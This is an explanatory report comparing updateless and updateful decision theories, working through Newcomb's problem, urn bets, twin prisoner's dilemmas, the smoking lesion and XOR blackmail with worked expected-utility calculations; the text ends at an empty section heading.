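# Updateless and Updateful Decision Theories: How They Differ and Where Their Verdicts Part

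## EDT, CDT, updating and policies

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain of the outcome. In most versions, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. These versions differ over which probabilities to use, including whether to use the agent's probabilities from before or after it learned something. Under an *updateful* theory, the agent first updates its probabilities on everything it has observed, then chooses the best action. Under an *updateless* theory, the agent finds the policy (a rule that covers every observation it might make) that was best before the observation came in, then does what that policy prescribes for what it observed. Both methods lead to the same act in most ordinary choices, but not in all.

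Suppose a neighbour offers you a bet on a fair coin. On heads she pays you $300, and on tails you pay her $100. She is a good judge of character and makes the offer only to people she thinks would pay if they lost. Before the toss the deal is worth ½ × $300 − ½ × $100 = $100 to you, so you accept. The coin lands tails and she asks for her money. You are moving abroad tomorrow, nobody else knows about the bet, she has no way to enforce it, and (for the sake of argument) you care only about dollars here. Now that the coin has landed tails, paying would cost you $100 and gain you nothing, which is a reason to refuse. But only people who would pay in this position tend to get the offer, and it was worth $100 to you before the toss, which is a reason to pay. Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is over which one should guide your choice.

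### Probabilities, actions and policies

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. In the examples here, each dollar adds one unit of utility, however many dollars the agent already has.

An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Two balls are drawn in turn without replacement, and you win $90 if you correctly name the colour of the second. The urn comes from *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), the post that introduced what became updateless decision theory; the bet is added here to keep the numbers simple. Before any draw, the probability that the second ball is red is ½. This is your *prior*, the probability you hold before an observation. On the prior, a bet on red has an expected utility of ½ × $90 = $45, and so does a bet on white.

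Now you see that the first ball is red. The *conditional probability* of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of B. Both balls are red with probability 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9, and the first is red with probability ½, so P(second red | first red) = 2/9 ÷ ½ = 4/9. *Updating* means replacing the prior, here ½, with this conditional probability. A bet on red is now worth $40 and a bet on white $50, so white is the better bet.

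Betting on white is an *action*. A *policy* assigns an action to each observation you might make, including the ones you turn out not to make. Two possible observations (a red or a white first ball) and two actions give four policies, and you can work out the value of each before the first draw.

| Policy | If the first ball is red | If the first ball is white | Expected winnings, judged from the prior |
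|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | bet red | bet red | $45 |
| Always white | bet white | bet white | $45 |
| Same colour | bet red | bet white | $40 |
| Other colour | bet white | bet red | $50 |

With *k* actions and *n* possible observations, there are *k*ⁿ policies, so the number grows quickly. The best policy here is to bet on the colour you did not see. After a red ball that means betting on white, which you would also choose by updating. Dai includes the urn to show that his theory, which has no explicit step of updating, still reproduces the effect of ordinary Bayesian reasoning (reasoning by conditional probabilities) where such reasoning is appropriate.

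The entry on updateless decision theory at LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this work first appeared, draws the contrast in the same terms. An updateless agent follows the mapping from observations to actions that is best according to its prior beliefs, while an agent following the standard theories picks the action that is best according to its beliefs at the moment of choice. The two approaches give the same answer in the urn case, partly because the balls come out as they do regardless of how you would bet. In the neighbour's deal, however, whether you get the offer depends on what she thinks you would do after losing.

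### Newcomb's problem

The two standard theories of rational choice are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Under both, an agent updates on its evidence. The theories differ on another point, usually illustrated with a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

You are offered a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined you and predicted your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected you to two-box. The predictor is right 99% of the time.

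Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists the conditions a case must meet to count as a Newcomb problem. Among other things, the predictor cannot see the future, and nobody can alter the boxes once the predictor has filled them. You then have ample time to think and can still change your mind. You play only once, so you have no reputation to build. The predictor must also be accurate for each choice separately, correctly predicting 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of those who take both. An overall success rate of 99% would not be enough, because a predictor could reach it by always forecasting two boxes in a population where almost everyone takes two.

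EDT and CDT fit one general template. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the expected utility of an act *a* as a sum over possible worlds *w*,

EU(a) = Σ P(w : a) × u(w),

where u(w) is the utility of the world and P(w : a) is a placeholder for some probability that links the world to the act. EDT fills the place with the conditional probability of the world given the act. CDT fills it with the probability that the world would come about if the agent were to perform the act.

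EDT, then, is the instruction to choose the option that would be the best news. With *o* for everything the agent has observed, the quantity to maximise is

E[U | a, o],

the expected utility given that one takes action *a* and has observed *o*. In Newcomb's problem the observation tells you the rules and shows you the $1,000, but it carries no information about what is in the opaque box. Your own choice does carry such information, because the predictor is usually right.

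- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

EDT favours one-boxing by a wide margin, and would still favour it if the predictor were only slightly better than a coin toss. If the predictor's accuracy is R, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever R × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005.

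CDT is the instruction to choose the option whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, it treats the way outcomes depend on options as causal rather than merely evidential. The quantity to maximise becomes

E[U | do(a), o].

The "do" marks an intervention. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes it as an operation on a diagram of causes and effects. You cut the arrows that lead into the point representing the agent's action, set that point to *a*, and trace what changes downstream. Everything upstream stays as it was. For example, if you see a barometer's needle drop, you should expect a storm, because low pressure causes both. If you push the needle down yourself, you learn nothing about the weather. Conditioning on an action treats it like the drop you saw, whereas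 "do" treats it like your push.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain the difference through the data needed to estimate each theory's quantity. For EDT, you could record what similar people saw, chose and received when they faced the same decision. For CDT, you would have to run a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns each person an action that the predictor could not have foreseen. Two-boxers in such a trial would find the million as often as one-boxers.

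Let *p* be your probability that the million is already in the box. Under the intervention, *p* is the same for every option.

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000.
- Two boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

If *p* is one half, these come to $500,000 and $501,000. If *p* is 0.01, they come to $10,000 and $11,000. Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 for every value of *p*, so a causal decision theorist can choose without estimating *p*.

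The two camps disagree about whether a correlation should count as a reason for an act that does nothing to produce it. Neal observes that fifty-seven years of debate have brought no consensus, and in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one. Neal thinks two-boxing is right in any version that could be staged today, when prediction is decent but far from perfect. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, because he argues that such accuracy would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. If the simulation is itself conscious, he argues, you cannot tell whether you are the person at the boxes or the simulation whose choice determines how they get filled, and CDT then favours one box too. The $1,000 advantage above depends on the usual assumption that you know you are the person at the boxes and that the prediction has already been made.

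### Where the updateless idea came from

The idea that one should judge something larger than the single act is older than the word "updateless", and the philosopher David Gauthier had been arguing for it since 1975. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, uses a story adapted from Hume. My crops ripen next week and yours a week later, and each of us does better if we harvest together. You will help me only if you expect me to help you in return. But I am selling my farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, so once you have helped me, helping you would only leave me worse off. If I judge every act by what it will bring from that moment on, I already know that I will not help you, so I cannot sincerely assure you that I will. You know this too, so you stay at home, and we both harvest alone.

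Gauthier concluded that I have mistaken what my reasons are. He held that I should assess my whole way of deliberating by its overall effect on how my life goes, including the effect of the actions it makes possible (here, giving an assurance you can believe) as well as the ones it selects. In his earliest statements of this view, he argued that if it was reasonable to acquire a disposition because it would make one's life go better, it is rational to act on it. Parfit (2001) objected that it could be rational to make oneself trustworthy and still irrational to do the trustworthy thing when the time comes. Much of the later argument over updateless theories repeats this exchange with predictors in place of farmers.

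Gauthier's mature view is not quite updateless. He did not want people bound by foolish promises, so he added a test under which a person should honour an assurance only if, when the time comes, they expect to end up better off by honouring it than if they had never given it. The farmer passes because sharing the harvest work leaves him better off than harvesting alone, even after he has repaid the help. The loser of the neighbour's coin bet appears to fail, because after tails he would have been better off never making the deal. Gauthier's test takes the result of the toss into account, whereas an updateless theory would count only what the deal was worth beforehand.

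The fully updateless versions appeared within a few months of each other. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* to 19 March 2009. Nesov's post describes a coin deal that the agent hears about only after losing it, so she has no earlier promise to keep. Dai's post followed on 13 August, and in February 2010 he revised the theory so that it chose among whole policies. Meacham, working in academic philosophy, reached a similar rule in a paper whose draft is dated 20 May 2009 and which was published in 2010. His "committal decision theory" prescribes the act that the agent would have wanted to bind herself to, given her initial probabilities, even if she never made a plan or promise. Meacham says this last feature distinguishes his proposal from those of Gauthier and two other philosophers of planning, Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen.

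Meacham's rule has an evidential and a causal version, which suggests that there are two distinctions to draw. One is whether to evaluate by evidence or by causes. The other is whether to judge actions after updating or policies by the prior. MacDermott and colleagues treat these as separate axes, so that a theory's position on one does not fix its position on the other. They use the plain names "EDT" and "CDT" for the updateful forms, as this report does from here on. The examples above illustrate the two distinctions separately. In Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT disagree even though you have observed nothing about the contents of the opaque box. After the neighbour's coin has landed tails, they agree, because given what you now know, paying is worse news and has a worse effect than keeping the $100. Any case for paying has to come from the value of the policy before the toss.

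## What each theory puts into the calculation

An updateful agent and an updateless agent can start with the same prior, utility for every outcome, list of available actions and observation *o*, but they use *o* differently.

An updateful agent goes through these steps:

1. Condition the prior on *o*.
2. For each action *a*, work out the expected utility with the new probabilities. This is E[U | a, o] for EDT and E[U | do(a), o] for CDT.
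3. Take the action with the highest figure.

An updateless agent leaves *o* until the end:

1. List the policies.
2. For each policy π, work out the expected utility with the prior. In the evidential version this is E[U | π].
3. Pick the policy π* with the highest figure.
4. Find the entry for *o* in π* and take that action, π*(o).

For the updateful agent, the observation changes the probabilities. For the updateless agent, it only shows which line of a finished table to read.

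As in the two calculations for Newcomb's problem, EDT lets the probabilities of what the agent cannot see vary with the action being considered, while CDT holds them fixed. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write these probabilities as P(s | a) and P(s), where *a* is the action and *s* is the unseen part of the world. After an observation *o*, an updateful agent also conditions on *o* in both cases. P(s | a) is undefined for any action the agent gives zero probability in advance, so Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model of the world to leave some doubt about what the agent will do.

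### Choosing a policy and dropping the observation

The updateless steps differ from the updateful ones in two ways, and it helps to try each change separately. MacDermott and colleagues do this with a diagram that has one point for the agent's decision and another for its *decision rule*, which determines how the decision depends on what the agent sees. When there is only one decision to make, the rule is the same as the policy. A predictor who studies the agent learns about the rule, so the diagram links the prediction to the rule. To act as it would ideally have precommitted to act, an agent must both choose the rule instead of the action and stop conditioning on its observation.

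If you choose a policy but keep the observation, you get the same values as you would by comparing actions. In the neighbour's coin bet, you have had the offer and the coin has landed tails, so the policy of paying after tails is worth −$100 and the policy of refusing is worth $0. The paying policy's advantage is that it gets you the offer, but you have already counted the offer as certain. If you drop the observation too, the paying policy is worth $100. The refusing policy is still worth $0, because a neighbour who judges you correctly never makes you the offer.

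Once you condition on *o*, usually only the policy's entry for *o* matters. Policies that share that entry then have the same value, so comparing policies amounts to comparing actions. MacDermott and colleagues find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy rather than an action makes any difference if you still condition on *o*. They therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

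Newcomb's problem itself is one exception. The observation there gives no information about the opaque box, so ignoring it changes nothing. But a causal theorist who intervenes on the rule instead of the act switches from two boxes to one, because the prediction depends on the rule. Another exception occurs when the agent has further choices ahead. Everitt and colleagues show that EDT then has two natural extensions, one conditioning on the next action and the other on the agent's whole future policy. The two can disagree because the plan for tomorrow can be evidence about the hidden state today, but they coincide when only one choice remains. Both are updateful, since they condition on everything that has happened so far.

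Dropping the observation without choosing a policy gives a worse result. In the urn from the previous section, you would forget the colour of the first ball and make a plain bet on red or white. Either bet is worth $45, whereas the policy of betting on the colour you did not see is worth $50.

### Six theories and their verdicts

MacDermott and colleagues combine the choice between updateful and updateless with three ways of evaluating an option: evidential, causal, and one from functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017. An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision function wherever anything computes that function, including inside a copy or a predictor. The classification represents this as an intervention in a *logical-causal* model. Changing your policy in such a model means supposing that your source code behaves differently everywhere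 it runs, whereas in an ordinary causal model it changes only you.

The table gives the quantity each theory maximises and its verdict in three problems. Transparent Newcomb is Newcomb's problem with both boxes clear. The predictor has put in the million only if it expected you to take just one box on seeing the money. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you and an opponent with identical source code each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives you a better outcome whichever choice your opponent makes, but you both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

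| Theory | Quantity maximised | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U ∣ a, o] | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | E[U ∣ do(a), o], causal model | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U ∣ do(a), o], logical-causal model | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U ∣ π] | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U ∣ do(π)], causal model | one box | one box | defect |
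| FDT | E[U ∣ do(π)], logical-causal model | one box | one box | cooperate |

An EDT agent takes one box when its choice is evidence about the contents, takes both when it can see the contents, and cooperates with its twin because cooperating is evidence that the twin will too. A CDT agent takes both boxes and defects because its act doesn't affect the boxes' contents or the twin. Updateful FDT matches EDT in all three problems. MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier work that describes this theory, and they expect it to differ from EDT in certain blackmail cases, where paying is good news about something the payment cannot affect.

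Updateless EDT gives the same three answers as FDT. The two seem to differ only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, and MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It is also easier to apply because, like updateless CDT, it needs the same kinds of data as its updateful form, but about policies instead of actions. For FDT, nobody can yet say even in principle what experiment would reveal the effects of a logical intervention.

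Updateless CDT takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem because the prediction is causally downstream of its policy, but it defects against a twin whose policy is not. The one-boxing verdict depends on modelling the prediction as an effect of the policy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, imagine a predictor that works from your DNA at birth. Nothing you choose after birth can causally affect that prediction, so CDT still favours two-boxing even if you are choosing a policy. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a 2026 LessWrong post, points out that going back to your earlier probabilities would not help if you still intervene on the act at the boxes. Two-boxing stays ahead by $1,000 whatever probabilities you assign to the contents.

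Comparing the columns shows which distinction each problem tests. In transparent Newcomb, the updateful theories all take two boxes and the updateless ones all take one. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, there is nothing to observe before choosing, so updating makes no difference, and only the two causal versions defect.

### When the two procedures agree

Most choices resemble the urn more than they do transparent Newcomb, and in those choices an updateless agent acts as an updateful one would. To see why, take the evidential version and split the value of a policy by what the agent might observe:

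E[U | π] = Σₒ P(o | π) × E[U | o, π].

In words, the value of the policy is the average of its values after each observation, weighted by how likely the observation is under that policy. This holds for every policy when each course of events contains exactly one of the listed observations. Now suppose two things.

- The policy does not affect what you observe, so P(o | π) is just P(o).
- After *o*, your expected payoff depends on the policy only through π(o), the action it assigns to *o*. Write this payoff as g(o, π(o)).

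The value of the policy becomes

E[U | π] = Σₒ P(o) × g(o, π(o)).

Each entry of the policy now appears in only one term of the sum. If you are free to fill in the entries in any combination, you can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. Since P(o) is positive and your choice does not change it, the best entry for *o* is the action with the highest g(o, a). This quantity equals E[U | a, o], because every policy that assigns *a* to *o* has the same expected payoff after *o*. The updateless calculation therefore splits into one updateful calculation for each observation, and the two agents act alike, apart from ties.

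The urn meets both conditions, so picking the better bet after each colour also gives you the best policy.

*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* gives a similar list of conditions for planning and updating to agree, and shows that this agreement depends heavily on using expected utility. Because expected utility is an average, the value of a plan today equals the average of its later values. Some rival rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes of a gamble. News can rule out some outcomes and change which of the rest count as worst, so an agent who reapplies such a rule after the news may overturn its own plan. The causal version also requires that intervening on the policy have the same value after *o* as intervening on the action. Newcomb's problem violates that condition, which is why CDT and updateless CDT disagree there even though the agent learns nothing.

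Keeping to expected utility and the evidential version, there are three ways for the agreement to fail.

**The policy changes which observation occurs.** P(o | π) then differs between policies, as in transparent Newcomb and the neighbour's original deal, where your policy affects whether you get the offer.

**The action planned for one observation changes the payoff after another.** Suppose the neighbour makes her offer to everyone, but after heads pays the $300 only to people she thinks would have paid her after tails. Heads and tails now each have probability ½ whatever your policy, but your payoff after heads depends on what you would do after tails. If she judges people correctly, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $300 − ½ × $100 = $100, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. When you condition on tails, you remove the heads term, the only one in which being willing to pay earns you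 anything.

**The same decision is made more than once.** The sum above allows one observation and one action in each course of events. If you forget an earlier choice, or if a copy of you faces the same choice, a single entry of the policy controls several actions. Say you win $100 only if you and a copy both press a button, and your policy is to press it with probability *p*. If you and the copy randomise separately, your expected winnings are *p*² × $100, which cannot be written as a sum with a separate term for each press. Cooper and colleagues study the general case, in which parts of the environment have policies that are functions of the agent's own. With an exact copy, the two policies are always identical. Updating also becomes harder to define, because you may not be able to tell from your observation which of the choices you are facing.

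### Dai's algorithm

*Towards a New Decision Theory* describes an agent that never updates. The agent is a computer program, *S*, whose input *X* is a string of bits encoding all the agent's memories and sensory data, and whose output *Y* is the decision. Dai also treats the universe as a program that runs *S* somewhere inside it. The agent does not know which program describes its universe, so it has a list of candidates P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. In the simplest case, it assigns a probability to each candidate and a utility to each way that candidate might run.

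When *X* arrives, the agent considers each possible output *Y* and works out how the candidate programs would run if *S* returned *Y* on input *X*, including programs that contain different code guaranteed to give the same output as *S*. An agent generally cannot work out all these consequences exactly, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities for them. The agent then returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai left open how the mathematical intuition should work, and how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

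The agent never revises its probabilities for the candidate programs, and in ordinary cases it does not need to. Suppose there are three candidates with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and *S* receives the input *X* only in the last two. If nothing in the first candidate depends on what *S* would return on *X*, that candidate adds the same amount to the value of every output, so it does not affect the comparison. Updating would remove it and raise the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, which would double every difference between the outputs' values but leave their order unchanged. Updating can change the result if the first candidate contains a predictor who simulates *S* on input *X*, because the agent's output then makes a difference there too, and an updateful agent would have removed that candidate.

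Dai's own version of the urn has the agent draw out all ten balls and announce, before each draw, the probability that the next one is red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. This is zero for a certain and correct forecast, and falls as the forecast gets worse. Suppose a fraction *q* of the remaining balls are red. An announcement of *r* then has an expected score of

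q × log₂ r + (1 − q) × log₂(1 − r),

which is highest at r = q. The announcements do not affect the draws, and each one affects only its own score, so the conditions for agreement hold. The function from past draws to announcements with the best average score is therefore the one that always reports the fraction of remaining balls that are red.

In Dai's sample run, the draws begin red, red, white, white, and the first five announcements are 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429 and 0.5. These are the conditional probabilities a Bayesian would report. The total score after ten draws is −7.98 and would be the same for any order of colours, because all 252 orders are equally likely. An agent that ignored the draws and announced 0.5 every time would score −10.

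This example shows that an updateless agent does learn from evidence, although the word "updateless" is commonly misread to mean that it refuses to. The agent at the urn responds to every ball. In the $90 bet on the second ball, seeing the first ball raises the value of the best policy from $45 to $50, so an updateless agent would pay up to $5 to see it. Unlike an updateful agent, it keeps counting the outcomes that its observation has ruled out, wherever its policy affects them. Soares and Fallenstein note that conditioning on what one observes is usually the best policy. An agent that chooses policies can always adopt that one. When another policy is better, it can choose that instead, which an agent that conditions on its observations cannot always do.

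### From single outputs to whole policies

Dai's 2009 algorithm, later named UDT1, does not quite match the four updateless steps at the start of this section. It chooses one output for the input it has received, and does not compare whole policies. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the two versions side by side. Let *E* be one complete account of how all the candidate programs might run, and let *M* be the mathematical intuition. On receiving *X*, a UDT1 agent finds the output *Y* that maximises

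Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

summing over every *E*. Here M(X, Y, E) is the probability of *E* if the algorithm were to return *Y* on input *X*. The input helps to specify the option under consideration, and the agent does not use it to rule out any programs.

Dai had assumed that choosing each output well would produce the best overall policy, but in 2010 he found an apparent counterexample. Two copies of an agent cannot communicate. One receives the input 1 and the other the input 2, and each must answer A or B. Each copy gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. Both copies care about the total.

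To value the answer A, the copy that received 1 needs a probability for what the algorithm returns on input 2. If it thinks A and B are equally likely there, each of its own answers is worth ½ × $20 = $10. The copy that received 2 faces the same tie, and if both break it by choosing A, they get nothing. It doesn't help for each to reason that the other will probably choose the same answer, because then both answers look worthless. UDT1 could still succeed if *M* happened to link A on input 1 with B on input 2, and B on input 2 with A on input 1, but nothing in UDT1 explains why *M* would contain those links.

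The repaired version, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first. For every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of *E* if the algorithm were to implement *f*. It finds the best mapping f* and only then returns f*(X). In the example there are four mappings. Those that give the same answer to both inputs are worth $0, and the two that give different answers are worth $20. The copies run the same calculation and settle the tie between the two good mappings in the same way, say for "A on 1, B on 2". Each then reads off its own entry, and they collect the $20.

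The problem can also arise without a tie. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and names either $10 or $20. It gets that sum only if a simulation of it, shown the opposite result, names the same sum. Suppose a UDT1 agent believes with probability *q* that the simulation names $20, and treats this as independent of its own answer. Naming $20 is worth 20*q* dollars and naming $10 is worth 10(1 − *q*) dollars, so the agent names $10 whenever *q* is below one third. A simulation with the same low expectations also names $10, so the agent gets $10. A UDT1.1 agent compares whole mappings from toss results to answers, finds that naming $20 after either result is worth $20, and names $20.

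The coordination failure arises even though a UDT1 agent never updates. The payoff after one observation depends on the action planned for another, so the agent cannot always find the best policy by choosing each action separately. As Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT, an FDT agent also chooses the output of its decision function on the current observation. MacDermott and colleagues warn against mistaking this for updatefulness, and for simplicity they treat FDT as choosing the whole policy.

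## How updateful EDT and updateful CDT compare

EDT and CDT differ only over whether the act may change the probabilities of facts it does not cause. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write this out in full. Let *K* be one way the facts that your act can't influence might be, and let V(a, K) be the expected utility of doing *a* if *K* holds, including everything that *a* would cause. After an observation *o*, the two quantities are

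EDT: Σ P(K | a, o) × V(a, K)

CDT: Σ P(K | o) × V(a, K),

summing over every *K*. If your act tells you nothing more about *K* once all the observations are in, the sums are equal and the two agents choose alike. If the act is still evidence about something it does not cause, the sums can differ, sometimes by enough to reverse the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give much the same condition: the theories agree where the act causes every correlation between itself and the rest of the world.

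An observation can remove or create evidence of this kind. MacDermott and colleagues show that in transparent Newcomb, your act is no longer evidence about the prediction once you can see the million, which is why EDT and CDT agree there. In the termite case below, an observation creates such evidence.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a twin

Yudkowsky and Soares use dollar payoffs in their version of the twin prisoner's dilemma. If you and your twin both cooperate, you each get $1,000,000, and if you both defect, you each get $1,000. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. You sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but you know that you both reason the same way.

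An EDT agent expects about $1,000,000 if it cooperates and about $1,000 if it defects, so it cooperates. A CDT agent defects, because defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever probability it assigns to its twin cooperating. The calculations are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out this similarity in 1979. Two EDT agents get $1,000,000 each, while two CDT agents get $1,000 each.

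EDT and CDT can disagree even when the other player is not a copy of you. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two prisoners each confess or stay silent. They serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Suppose you are 80% confident that your partner will do whatever you do. Given that you confess, you expect to serve 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years. Given that you stay silent, you expect to serve 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years. An EDT prisoner therefore stays silent, and would do so at any confidence above two thirds. A CDT prisoner confesses, because confessing shortens the sentence whatever the partner does.

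If a guard tells a prisoner the partner's choice beforehand, EDT and CDT both recommend confessing. An EDT prisoner who hears that the partner confessed will confess to serve five years instead of eight, and one who hears that the partner stayed silent will confess to go free. The EDT prisoner stays silent only when the partner's choice is unknown. This reversal underlies much of the trouble EDT has with information.

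Voting is a similar case involving more people. In an exercise in the textbook, your candidate's victory is worth 100 to you, defeat is worth −100, and going to vote is worth −1. The chance that a single vote decides the election is about one in ten thousand, so the causal benefit of voting is roughly 0.0001 × 200 = 0.02. This is far less than the 1 you lose by going to vote, so CDT recommends staying home. But you think that 1–2% of your candidate's supporters will reach the same decision as you, for the same reasons. If learning that you vote raises your probability that your candidate wins by more than half a percentage point, the expected gain exceeds 1, and EDT recommends voting.

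To a causal theorist, staying silent or voting in these cases brings good news about other people but leaves the agent worse off than the alternative would. Neal accepts the causal verdicts that one should defect and stay at home, given the usual assumptions, which rule out most people's actual motives for cooperating or voting. Isaacs and Levinstein, who go on to criticise EDT, give the evidential reply that someone working out how well an act would go should consider only the worlds where they perform it. In most of those worlds, the twin has done the same.

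### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Causal theorists have often used a medical example to argue against EDT. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Sjölander (2026) notes in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that statisticians call this confounding. The textbook's version gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, with an 80% probability of cancer given that you smoke and 20% given that you don't. Smoking then has an evidential value of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, against −2 for abstaining. An EDT agent therefore abstains, giving up the pleasure of smoking without improving its health, while a CDT agent smokes.

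The philosopher Ellery Eells answered with what became known as the *tickle defence*. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, you can notice the desire (the "tickle") before you act. The desire is then part of *o*, and acting on it gives you no further evidence about the lesion. P(cancer | smoke, o) therefore equals P(cancer | abstain, o), and an EDT agent smokes too. Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT but accept this defence in this case. They add that the example is also unfair to EDT because nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so there would be no correlation for them to worry about. They recommend that philosophers stop using the example.

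Eells also argued that the same defence makes EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because your beliefs and desires cause both the prediction and the choice. Isaacs and Levinstein think it is unclear whether this argument works.

An agent's beliefs about itself can also produce a bad correlation. In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent may take $1 or $100, and there is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will flip its choice, after which it would need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose an EDT agent is all but certain that it will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence of a cosmic ray, with an expected result of about $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so the agent takes the $1, as it expected. If it had expected to take the $100, it would have done that instead. A CDT agent takes the $100 whatever it expects, because its choice doesn't affect whether a ray has struck.

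### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a harder case for EDT, about a stock-trading program and a possible scandal. Yudkowsky and Soares retell it with termites, and it also appears in Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor who never errs and never lies finds out whether the rumour is true, forecasts what you would do on receiving a certain letter, and sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements holds:

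- You have termites.
- You will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.

In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of two". The sender did not put the termites there, and Yudkowsky, in an entry titled *termite dilemma*, objects to calling the problem blackmail because the word normally means something else.

When the letter arrives, an EDT agent reasons that paying means there are no termites and refusing means there are. Paying therefore has an expected utility of −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000, so the agent pays. A CDT agent assigns some probability *p* to termites after reading the letter, and its choice can't change whether the house is infested. Paying is worth −*p* × $1,000,000 − $1,000 and refusing is worth −*p* × $1,000,000, so it refuses for every value of *p*, including *p* = 1, the right value for an agent that knows it will refuse.

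Now compare the policies before any letter, with a 1% prior probability of termites.

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | no letter; lose $1,000,000 | letter; pay $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | letter; lose $1,000,000 | no letter; lose nothing | $10,000 |

Payers expect to lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, and refusers 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Out of a thousand payers and a thousand refusers, ten in each group have termites, but the payers also hand over $990,000 in total. If the prior probability of termites is *t*, the policy of paying costs (1 − *t*) × $1,000 more on average, so refusing is better unless termites are certain.

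An updateless EDT agent chooses its policy using this table, and refuses to pay. It still treats its choice of policy as evidence, but a policy of paying is not evidence about termites. Paying becomes evidence about termites only when the agent takes the letter as given. Similarly, suppose you flip two fair coins, and a bell rings only if they land differently. The coins are independent, but once you hear the bell, you can tell from one coin how the other landed. The letter likewise depends on both the agent's policy and the termites, so conditioning on the letter makes each of them evidence about the other.

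An updateful CDT agent does not pay, and neither does an updateless EDT agent. The fault therefore lies in combining EDT with updating.

The tickle defence does not help here. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge still pays, even if it knows in advance that it will. Only an agent that gives paying a probability of exactly zero avoids paying, because probabilities conditional on paying are then undefined. Soares and Fallenstein report that attempts to patch EDT by letting the agent reconsider partway through its deliberation have mostly failed.

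Among people who receive the letter, those who pay have sound houses and those who refuse have termites. Defenders of updateful EDT think this is the relevant comparison. But those who pay received the letter because they are people who pay. If they were people who refused, their houses would be just as sound and they would not have received the letter.

The CDT agent gets the better result, but his reasoning is odd. If he has termites and refuses to pay, he believes that paying would have left him with the same letter, the same termites and $1,000 less. In that case, the infallible predictor would have made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign of what goes wrong for CDT in other problems. An updateless agent would say that if he had paid, the letter would never have arrived.

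### Paying to stay ignorant

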